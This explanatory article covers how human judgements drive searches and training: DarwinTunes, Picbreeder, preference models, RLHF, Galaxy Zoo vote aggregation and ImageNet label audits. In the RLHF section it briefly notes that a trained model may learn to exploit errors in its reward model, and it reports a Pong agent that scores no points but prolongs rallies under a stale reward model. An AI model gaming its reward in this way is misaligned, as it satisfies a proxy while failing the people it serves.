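When many people judge the candidates, the search can continue after one person gets tired. *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes DarwinTunes, an Imperial College London experiment that bred music with the help of visitors to a website. The program keeps a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound and plays them to listeners in batches of 20. Listeners give each loop one of five scores, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". The program pairs up the ten best loops in the batch, mixes their musical elements to make 20 new ones, and discards the old 20. This counts as one generation, although it replaces only a fifth of the population.

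An experiment that evolved music loops using listeners' ratings ran for 2,513 generations, more than a hundred times as many as one person usually manages. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops. Each listener gave about 12 ratings on average, which took less than two minutes of listening, so most listeners can't have got very tired. Each loop received fewer than two ratings on average, so its score was noisy, and the search worked because it used so many scores.

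The music improved. In a separate test, volunteers who didn't know which generation each loop came from preferred the later ones. But Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off.

The listeners might have run out of improvements to choose, or stopped choosing consistently. To find out, Bob MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

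change in average appeal = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a loop's appeal, *w* is its number of offspring and *w̄* is the average number of offspring. Δ*z* is the average appeal of a loop's offspring minus the loop's own appeal. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average over all loops. The first term measures selection, or the extent to which more appealing loops have more offspring. The second measures transmission, or how much appeal is lost or gained between parent and offspring.

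For example, in a population of four loops, two have an appeal of 4 and two have an appeal of 2, so the average is 3. The better two have two offspring each and the others have none. Selection then contributes +1, because the parents' average is 4. If the children are as good as their parents, the new average is 4. If breeding makes them slightly worse, with an average of 3.5, transmission contributes −0.5 and the population's average rises only to 3.5. If the children average 3, transmission contributes −1 and cancels selection, so the average stays at 3 even though the listeners choose just as well as before.

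DarwinTunes was approaching that last situation. *Evolution of music by public choice* (2012) attributes the standstill mostly to a fall in the fidelity of transmission. Scientific American gives two likely reasons: recombination may separate elements that sound good only together, and mutation may easily damage pleasing music. Both would do more harm as the loops improve, because a random change usually makes a clear chord worse but leaves noise as noise. Judging by their chords and rhythms, the loops had not yet reached the most appealing combination.

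The equation can help a designer diagnose why scores have stopped rising. The designer can compare children's scores with their parents'. If the children consistently score worse, collecting more ratings wastes people's time, and the designer should reduce mutation or avoid breaking up combinations that work.

It is more doubtful how much DarwinTunes explains about real music. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that a trend towards more pleasing songs need not come from selection, because in culture the changes themselves may tend in that direction. This objection is weaker for the experiment itself, where a program made the changes at random. But composers decide what to change in their music, and *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* argues that an account of music has to include its makers as well as its audience. The method was also inefficient. MacCallum, quoted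 in Science Illustrated's *The evolution of music*, estimated that one four-bar jingle took ten and a half days of human time.

### When tastes differ

Pooling ratings assumes that people are trying to measure the same thing. If they are, their errors partly cancel, and the average of four independent ratings has half the typical error of a single rating. But if people want different things, averaging only determines whose preferences prevail, without removing the disagreement.

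Suppose six out of ten listeners give a harsh techno loop 5 points and a gentle piano loop 1, and the other four do the reverse. The techno loop averages 3.4 and the piano loop 2.6. A bland third loop, to which half the listeners give 3 and half give 4, averages 3.5. If the program keeps only the loop with the highest average, it breeds from one to which no one gave 5 points. Without the bland loop, it would keep the techno loop and drop the piano loop that four listeners preferred. Breeding the techno loop with the piano loop might produce loops that neither group likes.

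Voting for a single favourite has a similar problem. *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* describes an experiment in which 13 volunteers listened to five versions of a tune and the version with the most votes went on to the next round. A version could win a round with four votes, even if the other nine volunteers disliked it.

The result also depends on who takes part. Armand Leroi, who worked on DarwinTunes, told Scientific American that the loops sounded like electronic dance music, perhaps because that was what visitors to such a website liked. A designer can check for this by looking at the spread of scores as well as the average. If many candidates get mostly 1s and 5s, splitting the users into groups and giving each group its own population may be better.

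### Picbreeder's shared archive

On Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida opened in 2007, each user breeds pictures by clicking on the ones they like, without pooling their choices with other users'. They can publish the result in a shared archive, and other users can then start their own search from any published picture. Each picture comes from a small network that calculates the brightness of every point from that point's position. The network can grow as it mutates, so later pictures can be more complex than earlier ones.

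The archive gets around fatigue by letting users continue from pictures that others have bred. If ten users in succession each breed a picture for 15 generations, the last picture has 150 generations behind it, but nobody has worked for more than about a quarter of an hour. Each new user also starts fresh, from a picture that interests them. Users don't have to agree, either. Someone who sees a face in a picture and someone who sees a teapot can both continue from it, and the original stays in the archive for others to use.

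Many of the most striking pictures came from users who were aiming for something else, or for nothing in particular. Stanley has described starting with another user's alien face and noticing, as he bred it, that the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels. He ended up with a car. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to start with an alien face, because it doesn't look like a car. A search that always selects the candidate most similar to the goal discards such intermediate steps, while a user who selects whatever looks interesting may keep them.

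Brian Woolley and Stanley tested this idea in 2011 by having a program evolve pictures towards ones from the site, with similarity to the finished picture as the fitness function. The program mostly failed to reproduce them, although it used the same kind of network and had far more generations than the users needed. This supports the argument, but pixel similarity is a crude goal, and a better one might have worked. The famous pictures are also a selection from thousands, most of which led to nothing notable. Researchers revisited the experiment in 2026 with AI models in place of the users.

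Picbreeder's method suits people who want to discover something. It would be useless to a witness trying to recreate one particular face. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will continue from a user's picture.

### Paying people to choose

A designer who can't attract volunteers can pay people for their judgements. In 2013, Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen bred pictures using paid workers from an online marketplace. They found that they got more for their money if a program first evolved the pictures using a formula for visual appeal. The formula was too crude to complete the search, but using it first meant they didn't have to pay people to look at the noise that such searches start with.

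When the judges are paid workers, the budget is a sum of money. Suppose five workers in each generation are paid 5 cents each to pick the best few of 20 pictures. A hundred generations cost $25. If the five workers answer at the same time and each answer takes ten minutes to arrive, the search takes almost 17 hours, because the program can't breed the next generation until it has the current choices.

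Paying workers to make the choices solves the problem of fatigue, but they have less reason to choose carefully. A potter choosing between vase designs wants a good vase, while a paid worker gets 5 cents for any click. To check for careless clicking, a designer can repeat a screen with the pictures in a different order and see whether the worker chooses the same ones, although this adds to the cost. Workers can also judge only by their own taste, so they can say which logo looks friendlier to them but not which one a particular customer would prefer.

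### When people also write the variants

In a human-based genetic algorithm, such as Kosorukoff's Free Knowledge Exchange, people create the new candidates as well as judge them. For text, a program can ask each person to write a solution, combine two existing ones, or choose the better of two.

Lixiu Yu and Jeffrey Nickerson ran such a loop with drawings in 2011. They paid people to sketch chairs for children, had others rate the sketches, and asked a new group to combine pairs of existing chairs into new designs. More than a thousand people took part over three generations of designs. Raters found the third generation more creative than the first. Participants kept features from the chairs they were given, but also changed some and added new ones.

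A random mutation usually makes a good candidate worse, so the transmission part of the Price equation tends to be negative, and in DarwinTunes it eventually cancelled the effect of the listeners' choices. But a person who combines two chairs can see which parts belong together and can correct a fault in both parents, so the children can be better than their parents on average. The population then improves even if selection is weak. Discover's *The return of the repressed* quotes MacCallum and colleagues suggesting a step in this direction, in which listeners could choose among variants of a loop, in effect composing, before releasing it to the others.

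Creating a variant takes people much longer than judging one. If drawing a chair takes five minutes and judging one takes three seconds, one new drawing takes as long as 100 judgements. Asking people to create variants therefore makes sense when a program's random changes nearly always do damage, as they do with text and with designs whose parts have to fit together. The designer should also keep people from judging their own variants, since they have a reason to vote for them.

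## Predicting a person's judgements so that fewer are needed

If a potter has picked nine tall vases and passed over nine squat ones, a program can guess what they will think of the next tall vase without asking. It does this with a preference model, which learns from a person's past judgements to predict the next ones. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The person judges a first batch of candidates.
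2. The program fits a preference model to those judgements.
3. The model scores a much larger number of new candidates.
4. The program picks a few candidates whose judgements would be informative, and the person judges them.
5. The program refits the model to all the judgements so far and returns to step 3.

The potter can use these predictions to judge fewer vases, or to search through more vases with the same effort. Suppose the program breeds 200 vases in each generation and shows the potter only the 20 with the highest predicted scores. Over 15 generations the potter still looks at 300 vases, but the search covers 3,000.

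### Predicted fitness in evolutionary search

A very simple way to predict people's preferences is to assume that they like whatever resembles their last choice. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues tested this at the University of Nevada, Reno, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*. Their program keeps a population of 100 designs and shows nine to the user, who picks the best. It then scores every other design by how many digits of its genome match the chosen design's.

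The test used strings of 100 ones and zeros and a simulated user that always picked the string with the most ones. A random string has about 50 ones. After 20 picks, the best string had 70 on average. An ordinary interactive genetic algorithm did about as well, but its user had to make 200 ratings, one for each of the ten members of the population in each of 20 generations.

The user still has to look at nine designs to make each pick, which comes to 180 designs instead of 200. This would help someone who finds scoring tiring, but someone who has to listen to each tune would save little time.

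Quiroz and colleagues raised the result from 70 to 76 with the same 20 picks by letting the program breed designs for five generations between picks. However, this makes the result depend more on each pick. When the simulated user miscounted the ones, with a standard deviation of two, the result fell to 67 if the program showed the nine designs with the highest predicted scores, and to 72 if it showed nine random ones. The top nine all resemble the last pick, so after a bad pick the user has little else to choose from. The system should therefore always include some candidates that the model didn't recommend. Otherwise, the person never sees a good candidate with a low predicted score and can't correct the model's mistake.

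In *A Study on Application of Fitness Inference Method to PC-IGA*, Watanabe, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi used prediction to reduce the number of comparisons a person makes when adjusting a hearing aid. Users of their Nagoya University system compare two settings at a time. Sixteen settings compete in a knockout tournament of 15 matches, and new settings bred from the winners replace the losers. Users normally need about ten tournaments, or 150 comparisons. In the study, the program predicted the winners of some matches from how similar settings had done before, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 simulated searches.

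| Matches that the program decides | Wrong predictions | Comparisons needed for the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 150 |
| The whole first round | 21% | About 105 |
| The first two rounds | 28% | Not reached in 30 tournaments |
| Only those with a large predicted gap, never the final | 12.9% | About 90 |

Predicting the first round removes eight of the 15 matches in each tournament, but it saved only 30% of the work because wrong predictions made the search take about 15 tournaments instead of ten. Skipping only the matches with a large predicted gap saved 40%, since those are the easiest to predict.

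The simulated users judged each setting by its similarity to a target, so this test doesn't show how well the program would predict a real person. In a separate test without prediction, eight of nine people found the tournaments less of a burden overall than rating 20 sounds at a time. One complaint was about having to compare two settings that were both clearly bad. The rule that saved 40% would keep most of those matches, because two bad settings have similar predicted scores.

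Real people are harder to predict. In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006), users scored designs for part of a tiny machine. Four simple rules predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time, which Kamalian and colleagues equate to halving the user's effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but worse on the user test data, because people scored the designs so differently. A crude model may be the better choice when there are only a few dozen judgements to learn from. The system's designer should check the model against later judgements by the same person before using it to replace any.

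The meaning of a rating shifts during a search, so the model may also have to fit contradictory data. Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, suggest carrying a few candidates over to the next generation so that the user rates them twice. If these candidates score 1 lower on average the second time, the program adds 1 to every score in the new generation before fitting the model. In simulations, the search then improved much faster over the first six generations. Using only recent ratings also helped.

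### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons avoid the problem of shifting ratings, but the program still needs a score for each candidate. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If candidate A has the score *a* and candidate B the score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

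Here e is the constant 2.718. With scores of 1 and 0, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 6 and 5 also give 73%.

To learn from a comparison, the program raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. That amount is a fixed step multiplied by the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer. For A at 1, B at 0 and a step of 0.5, the two possible answers have these effects:

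| The person prefers | Change in each score | New scores of A and B | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as predicted | 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 78% |
| B, against the prediction | 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 57% |

A surprising answer therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

So far, each comparison affects only the two candidates in it. A preference model calculates scores from the candidates' features, so a comparison can also affect other candidates. Suppose a vase's score is the sum of its height, width and neck width, each measured in tens of centimetres and multiplied by a weight. All three weights start at zero. The potter prefers vase C from the earlier example (24 cm high, 14 wide, neck 3) to vase F (15, 12 and 5). C is 9 cm taller and 2 cm wider, and its neck is 2 cm narrower. With a step of 1, the same rule sets the weights to 0.45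 for height, 0.10 for width and −0.10 for neck width.

These weights also score vases that were not in the comparison. Vase A (30, 10 and 4) gets 1.41 and vase B (12, 18 and 9) gets 0.63, so the model now predicts a 69% chance that the potter prefers A to B.

That prediction may be right for the wrong reason. It relies mostly on height because C and F differ most in height, but the potter may have chosen C for its narrow neck. Having the potter compare two vases of the same height with different necks would help settle this far more than another comparison of a tall vase with a short one.

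### Choosing which pair to ask about

A predicted probability near 50% can mean that the model has too little data about a pair, or that the two candidates are equally good. In the second case another answer adds little information, so a program that asks about the pairs closest to 50% can waste questions.

To distinguish these cases, the program can fit several models to the same judgements, each with a different random starting point or a different sample of the data. If three models all give A a 50% chance, the pair is probably a toss-up. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the existing judgements aren't enough to predict the answer, so the program should ask the person.

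Preferential Bayesian optimisation chooses pairs to find one excellent candidate. Its model gives every candidate an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty, which is narrow for candidates similar to those the person has judged and wide for unfamiliar ones. A common rule is to compare the current favourite with the rival that has the largest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which it would beat the favourite, counting a defeat as zero. Suppose the favourite's score is 2.0, give or take 0.1. One rival has 1.9, give or take 0.1, another has 1.8, give or take 1, and a third has 0.2, give or take 1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected improvements are about 0.02, 0.31 and 0.01. The program should pair the favourite with the second rival, because that rival could turn out to be much better, while the first could win only narrowly and the third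 is unlikely to win.

*LAPPI* (2025) notes that interactive design tools first used evolutionary algorithms to work with people's preferences, and more recently Bayesian optimisation. With Bayesian optimisation, people judge few poor candidates, so the model of their preferences remains inaccurate for those candidates. This is fine for someone who wants one good vase, but a model that will score everything an AI system produces during training has to be accurate over a wider range.

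The program can also take the person's fatigue into account. In simulations for *QUIVER* (2026), the penalty for asking one of the more complex questions grew each time the program asked one. Without this fatigue penalty, the program asked 159 questions. With the highest penalty, it asked 70, and its average shortfall from the best result rose from zero to 14%. That average comes from only five runs, which varied widely.

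### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a formula to reward its actions and making well-rewarded ones more likely. Many tasks have no such formula, and a person can't give every reward instead, because the system may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this with the same loop as evolutionary search. They mention Picbreeder among the earlier work on optimising things with human preferences.

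Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A preference model, known in this role as a reward model, learned from these choices by adding up the predicted reward over each clip and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Meanwhile, the system kept practising to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which produced new behaviour for the person to compare.

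| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training with the true reward formula |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
| A simulated robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Consistent backflips, landing upright |

The backflip shows the method's value best, since it isn't clear how anyone would write a formula for a good one. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and human labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. Cutting the number of comparisons much further would therefore have saved little money.

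Christiano and colleagues also had to allow for careless clicks, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a model that scores A 5 points higher than B would predict with over 99% probability that the person will choose A, and one mistaken click on B would change the scores by almost the maximum amount. The assumption reduces that change to about a ninth of its size.

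The person had to keep giving comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one system learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. The comparisons covered only the system's early, unskilled play, and the reward model was unreliable once the system played differently. The program asked about the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, but this helped less consistently, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

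With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes three standard stages of training. The developer first trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote, then fits a reward model to people's comparisons, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest form of this process, people make no more comparisons after the reward model is fitted.

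Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much a developer can gain by collecting new comparisons during training. Their program at Google DeepMind generates 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and asks about the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it would ask about "positive" and "Neutral." but not about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." It updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

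Some of this tenfold saving comes from the frequent updates rather than the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The judge in all these tests was another AI model, trained on real human feedback, whose choices between answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Real people's choices are less regular, so the saving with them may be smaller.

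### Human and AI feedback at the leading laboratories

Developers now combine people's comparisons with feedback from AI models. Anthropic refines its Claude models with prepared examples, people's ratings and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that these principles also help to rank responses and create synthetic training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company engages some of the human judges through data-work platforms to choose between answers.

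Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data and reinforcement learning data among the material for later stages of training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used information from users, human trainers and researchers, and it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds examples generated by other AI models and data that experienced professionals helped create. It doesn't mention ratings or reward models, so their share of the training is unclear. Some tasks need neither, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code.

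### People who never judged the model

The potter looks at a vase's design before making it and can reject it if the preference model was wrong, losing only a few minutes. But a language model is used by people who took no part in the comparisons, and it answers questions the judges never saw. The judges approved only sample answers, and the finished system may have learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

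The reward model also blends its judges' preferences. If 60% of them prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the Bradley–Terry formula scores short answers 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if every judge only slightly preferred short answers. Training that only maximises the reward would produce short answers every time, even for users who strongly prefer long ones.

Some users contribute judgements. For example, Anthropic's training data includes conversations that users submit as feedback. But these users have already received the answer they are judging, so their feedback can only improve a later model.

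A developer can also choose the judges more carefully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing judges and choosing comparisons as parts of the same problem, and discusses methods that send each question to the people whose expertise should help most. This can make the reward model more accurate when there is a right answer, but if experts and users want different things, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

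## Classifying images by combining many people's answers

Whether a galaxy in an image has spiral arms is a question of fact, unlike which of two vases someone prefers. When people classify images, a program can therefore treat their answers as repeated measurements of the same fact and combine them into a single label. This step, called aggregation, works well unless people all make the same mistake.

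### One galaxy's path through Galaxy Zoo

Astronomers opened the Galaxy Zoo website in 2007 and asked the public to help classify nearly a million galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a later round, in which volunteers made almost four million classifications of 47,347 images between October 2022 and May 2023. Volunteers answer a tree of questions about each image, and only those who say the galaxy has features or a disk are asked about spiral arms.

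Suppose 40 volunteers classify one galaxy like this:

| Question | People who answer | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, featured or not a galaxy? | 40 | Featured (30) | 75% |
| Is it a disk seen from the side? | 30 | No (27) | 90% |
| Are there spiral arms? | 27 | Yes (18) | 67% |
| How many arms? | 18 | Two (9) | 50% |

*Galaxy Zoo* (2014), a paper on barred galaxies, explains that the project divides the votes for an answer by the number of people who reached that question. The 67% for spiral arms therefore means that 18 out of 27 people reported seeing them, which is only 45% of all 40 volunteers. The shares for later questions are also less certain because fewer people answer. The typical chance error is about 7 percentage points for the first question and 12 for the last.

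The catalogue gives these shares and leaves astronomers to choose a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives a smaller sample with fewer mistakes. When a program needs a single label, it can take the answer with the most votes, as *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) does with votes from another round.

The project normally retired an image (stopped showing it to volunteers) after 40 people had classified it, or sooner if a model had predicted the answer with enough confidence. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) reports a similar number of votes in an earlier round, with a median of 44 per galaxy.

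Simpler questions need fewer votes. In a follow-up on mobile phones, volunteers only had to say whether an image contained a gravitational lens, a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of something behind it. The project retired an image after ten votes, or after six if all of them were "no". This rule saves work but loses some faint lenses. If each volunteer has a 50% chance of missing a lens, six in a row will miss it 1.6% of the time, rising to 12% if the chance is 70%.

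The right number of votes also depends on what the labels are for. Euclid, a European space telescope, will photograph about 100 million galaxies in enough detail to classify, far more than volunteers could look at. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), by Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues, describes how the project used volunteers' votes to train a model. It asked for only five votes on each of about 110,000 galaxies. At 40 votes each, the same number of votes would have covered about 13,750. Walmsley and colleagues expected the model to gain more from seeing varied galaxies than from having less noisy labels, though they didn't test this. To check the model, they collected 25 votes on each of another 3,500 galaxies. The vote shares it predicted were typically within 10 percentage points of the volunteers'.

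### How much each extra answer adds

Suppose an image belongs to one of two categories and each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Five people produce a correct majority when at least three of them are right:

- All five are right: 0.8⁵ = 33%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41%
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20%

The total is 94%. The 5 and the 10 are the numbers of ways to choose who is wrong. The same calculation for other groups gives:

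| People | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 27% |

Each extra answer improves accuracy less than the one before. For 10,000 images at 10 cents an answer, going from one answer per image to five removes about 1,420 errors and costs an extra $4,000, about $2.82 per error removed. Going from five to nine costs another $4,000 but removes only about 380 more errors, at more than $10 each.

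A program can get the accuracy of five answers for less money by asking people one at a time and stopping when one category has three votes, as TurKit's sorting program did. With people who are right 80% of the time, this takes 3.6 answers on average. But the program has to wait for each answer before asking for another.

The last column of the table shows that voting lowers accuracy when people are wrong more often than right. Few people are that bad at a task overall, but some images mislead nearly everyone.

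### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose one image in ten is misleading, so that each person has a 20% chance of classifying it correctly. On the other images each person is right about 87% of the time, which keeps the overall average at 80%. A majority of five is then right 89% of the time instead of 94%. Asking a thousand people raises this only to 90%, because the majority gets almost every misleading image wrong.

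Distant galaxies cause this problem in Galaxy Zoo. Their images show less detail, so the spiral arms disappear and volunteers classify the galaxy as smooth. All 40 may agree on that answer because it fits the image, even though the galaxy has spiral arms. Some rounds of the project corrected for this by estimating how people would have voted if the galaxy had been closer. Pearson and colleagues didn't, partly because they had no distance estimate for about a fifth of the images.

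Agreement among volunteers therefore doesn't prove that a label is right. Comparing their answers with experts' helps only if the experts know something the volunteers don't. *Environmental Dependence of Galaxy properties* (2026) puts the agreement between experts and Galaxy Zoo 2's corrected votes at about 90%, but an expert who looks at the same blurred image may miss the same spiral arms. Checking the labels against sharper images from a better telescope would be a stronger test.

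### Giving accurate people more weight

A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some people are much better than others. If there are two equally likely categories and people make mistakes independently, the best weight for a person who is right with probability *p* is:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Someone who is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to give a correct answer as a wrong one, so their weight is ln 19, or 2.94. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.405, and seven such people have a combined weight of 2.84. If the first person answers "spiral" and the other seven answer "elliptical", the program should choose "spiral", though with only 53% confidence. If an eighth such person also answered "elliptical", the decision would be reversed.

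Usually nobody knows in advance how accurate each person is. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a solution in 1979, which they applied to doctors' assessments of patients. A simplified version works like this:

1. Guess the label of each image by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rate by comparing their answers with those labels.
3. Give each person a weight based on their error rate, and count the votes again.
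4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Suppose workers A to E each classify ten galaxies. On the tenth, A and B answer "spiral" and the other three answer "elliptical", so the first guess is "elliptical".

| Worker | Matches with the first labels | Weight | Matches after the tenth label changes | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
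| C | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |
| D | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |
| E | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

On the tenth galaxy, A and B have a combined weight of 2.77, against 2.10 for the other three, so the program changes the label to "spiral". This improves A's and B's records and worsens the others'. In the next round the weights are 4.39 against 0.81 and no label changes, so the program stops. E now has a weight of zero, because being right half the time is no better than guessing at random.

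These weights imply a 66% chance that the galaxy is a spiral after the first recount and 97% after the second, although nobody has given a new answer. The figure rises because the program counts its own relabelling as evidence about the workers. The full method keeps the probability instead of rounding it to a definite label, so in the second round A would get credit for only about two-thirds of a correct answer. But with just ten images per person, the result would still be unreliable.

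The full method also estimates a separate error rate for each category, since people can be good at recognising one and bad at another. Suppose a worker answers "spiral" for half of all spirals and for only 5% of ellipticals. An answer of "spiral" from this worker raises the odds in favour of a spiral tenfold, while an answer of "elliptical" less than doubles the odds in favour of an elliptical.

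Weighting doesn't correct shared mistakes. If C, D and E copied all their answers from each other, they would form the majority on every image, and the method would rate them as perfect. The procedure can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes, so it may never correct a bad first guess.

Galaxy Zoo has had little need to weight volunteers' answers. In the 2022 round, the project's usual formula would have reduced the weight of only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so Pearson and colleagues counted everyone equally. In earlier rounds, weighting had mainly removed a few people who answered "star or artifact" hundreds of times, apparently because that answer led straight to the next image. The 2022 round added follow-up questions after that answer, and the behaviour disappeared.

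### Careless workers and ambiguous images

Paid workers have more reason to rush than volunteers do, so requesters often mix in test questions, which are images whose labels they already know. Test questions can expose a group of people who share a mistake, because the correct answers come from outside the group. With two categories, the results of two possible rules are:

| Pass mark | Someone who guesses passes | Someone right 80% of the time passes | Someone right 95% of the time passes |
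|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 14 out of 20 | 6% | 91% | Over 99% |

Both rules catch most guessers, but the shorter, ten-question test also rejects a third of the people who are right 80% of the time, even though a majority vote of five such people would be right on 94% of images. The answer key also has to be accurate, because if 12% of its labels are wrong, even a perfect worker will fail the ten-question test 11% of the time.

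Rejecting workers after paying them is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, but had to discard the answers of 23, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

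Disagreement can also come from the image. Suppose 20 people who are each right about clear images 95% of the time split 11 to 9 on a galaxy. Nine or more of them would be wrong about a clear image only about once in five million times, so this image is almost certainly ambiguous or misleading. A careless worker, by contrast, disagrees with the others even on images where everyone else agrees.

Crowd workers' disagreements carry this kind of information, at least for text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two crowd workers were 10 percentage points more likely to give different answers about a text if other human annotators had disagreed about it. But the crowd workers were less reliable than those annotators, so carelessness probably caused some of their disagreement.

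A designer can replace a careless worker, but an ambiguous image stays ambiguous however many people vote on it. For such images, it may be better to store the spread of answers, such as 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist, which is called a soft label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a project that collected 11 more answers for each ambiguous case to make these labels more precise. The project also corrected for people's tendency to accept a proposed label when they are unsure.

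### What went wrong with ImageNet's labels

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and test image classifiers. To build it, a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li typed category names into image search engines. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the results with a definition of the category and chose the images that matched. The team collected more votes for harder categories, since people agree more easily about cats than about Burmese cats. The team had people check a sample of 80 categories, and on average 99.7% of the labels were correct.

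Later audits found far more errors in the 50,000 images that researchers use to score models on 1,000 of the categories. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel these images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed none.

One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows why more votes wouldn't have helped. The snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues found the mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Workers who compared it with pictures of the Saharan snake would probably have confirmed the label, however many were asked.

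Other audits found different error rates because they looked for errors in different ways. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), 1.5% of 10,000 images had a label that no annotator chose, which counts only the most obvious mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels and Mechanical Turk workers to check them, and estimated an error rate of about 6%. The software left 89% of the images unflagged. Experts then examined a sample of these and judged about 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate to about 20%.

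*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with those from an earlier complete audit. The error rate was 11.1% according to the new labels and 15.7% according to the earlier ones, but the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. These figures imply that both sets judged the original label wrong for only about 6% of images. The rest of the estimated error rate depends heavily on who labels the images and what instructions they have.

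Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked for tiny ones. They then asked instead for objects that a person notices immediately, and kept revising the rules as annotators found new problems. A designer who sees frequent disagreement should therefore check the instructions before blaming the workers.

Wrong labels also distort comparisons between models. Correcting the labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but the score of EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's own labels, so it may have learned some of their peculiarities and scored higher on the original labels by reproducing them.

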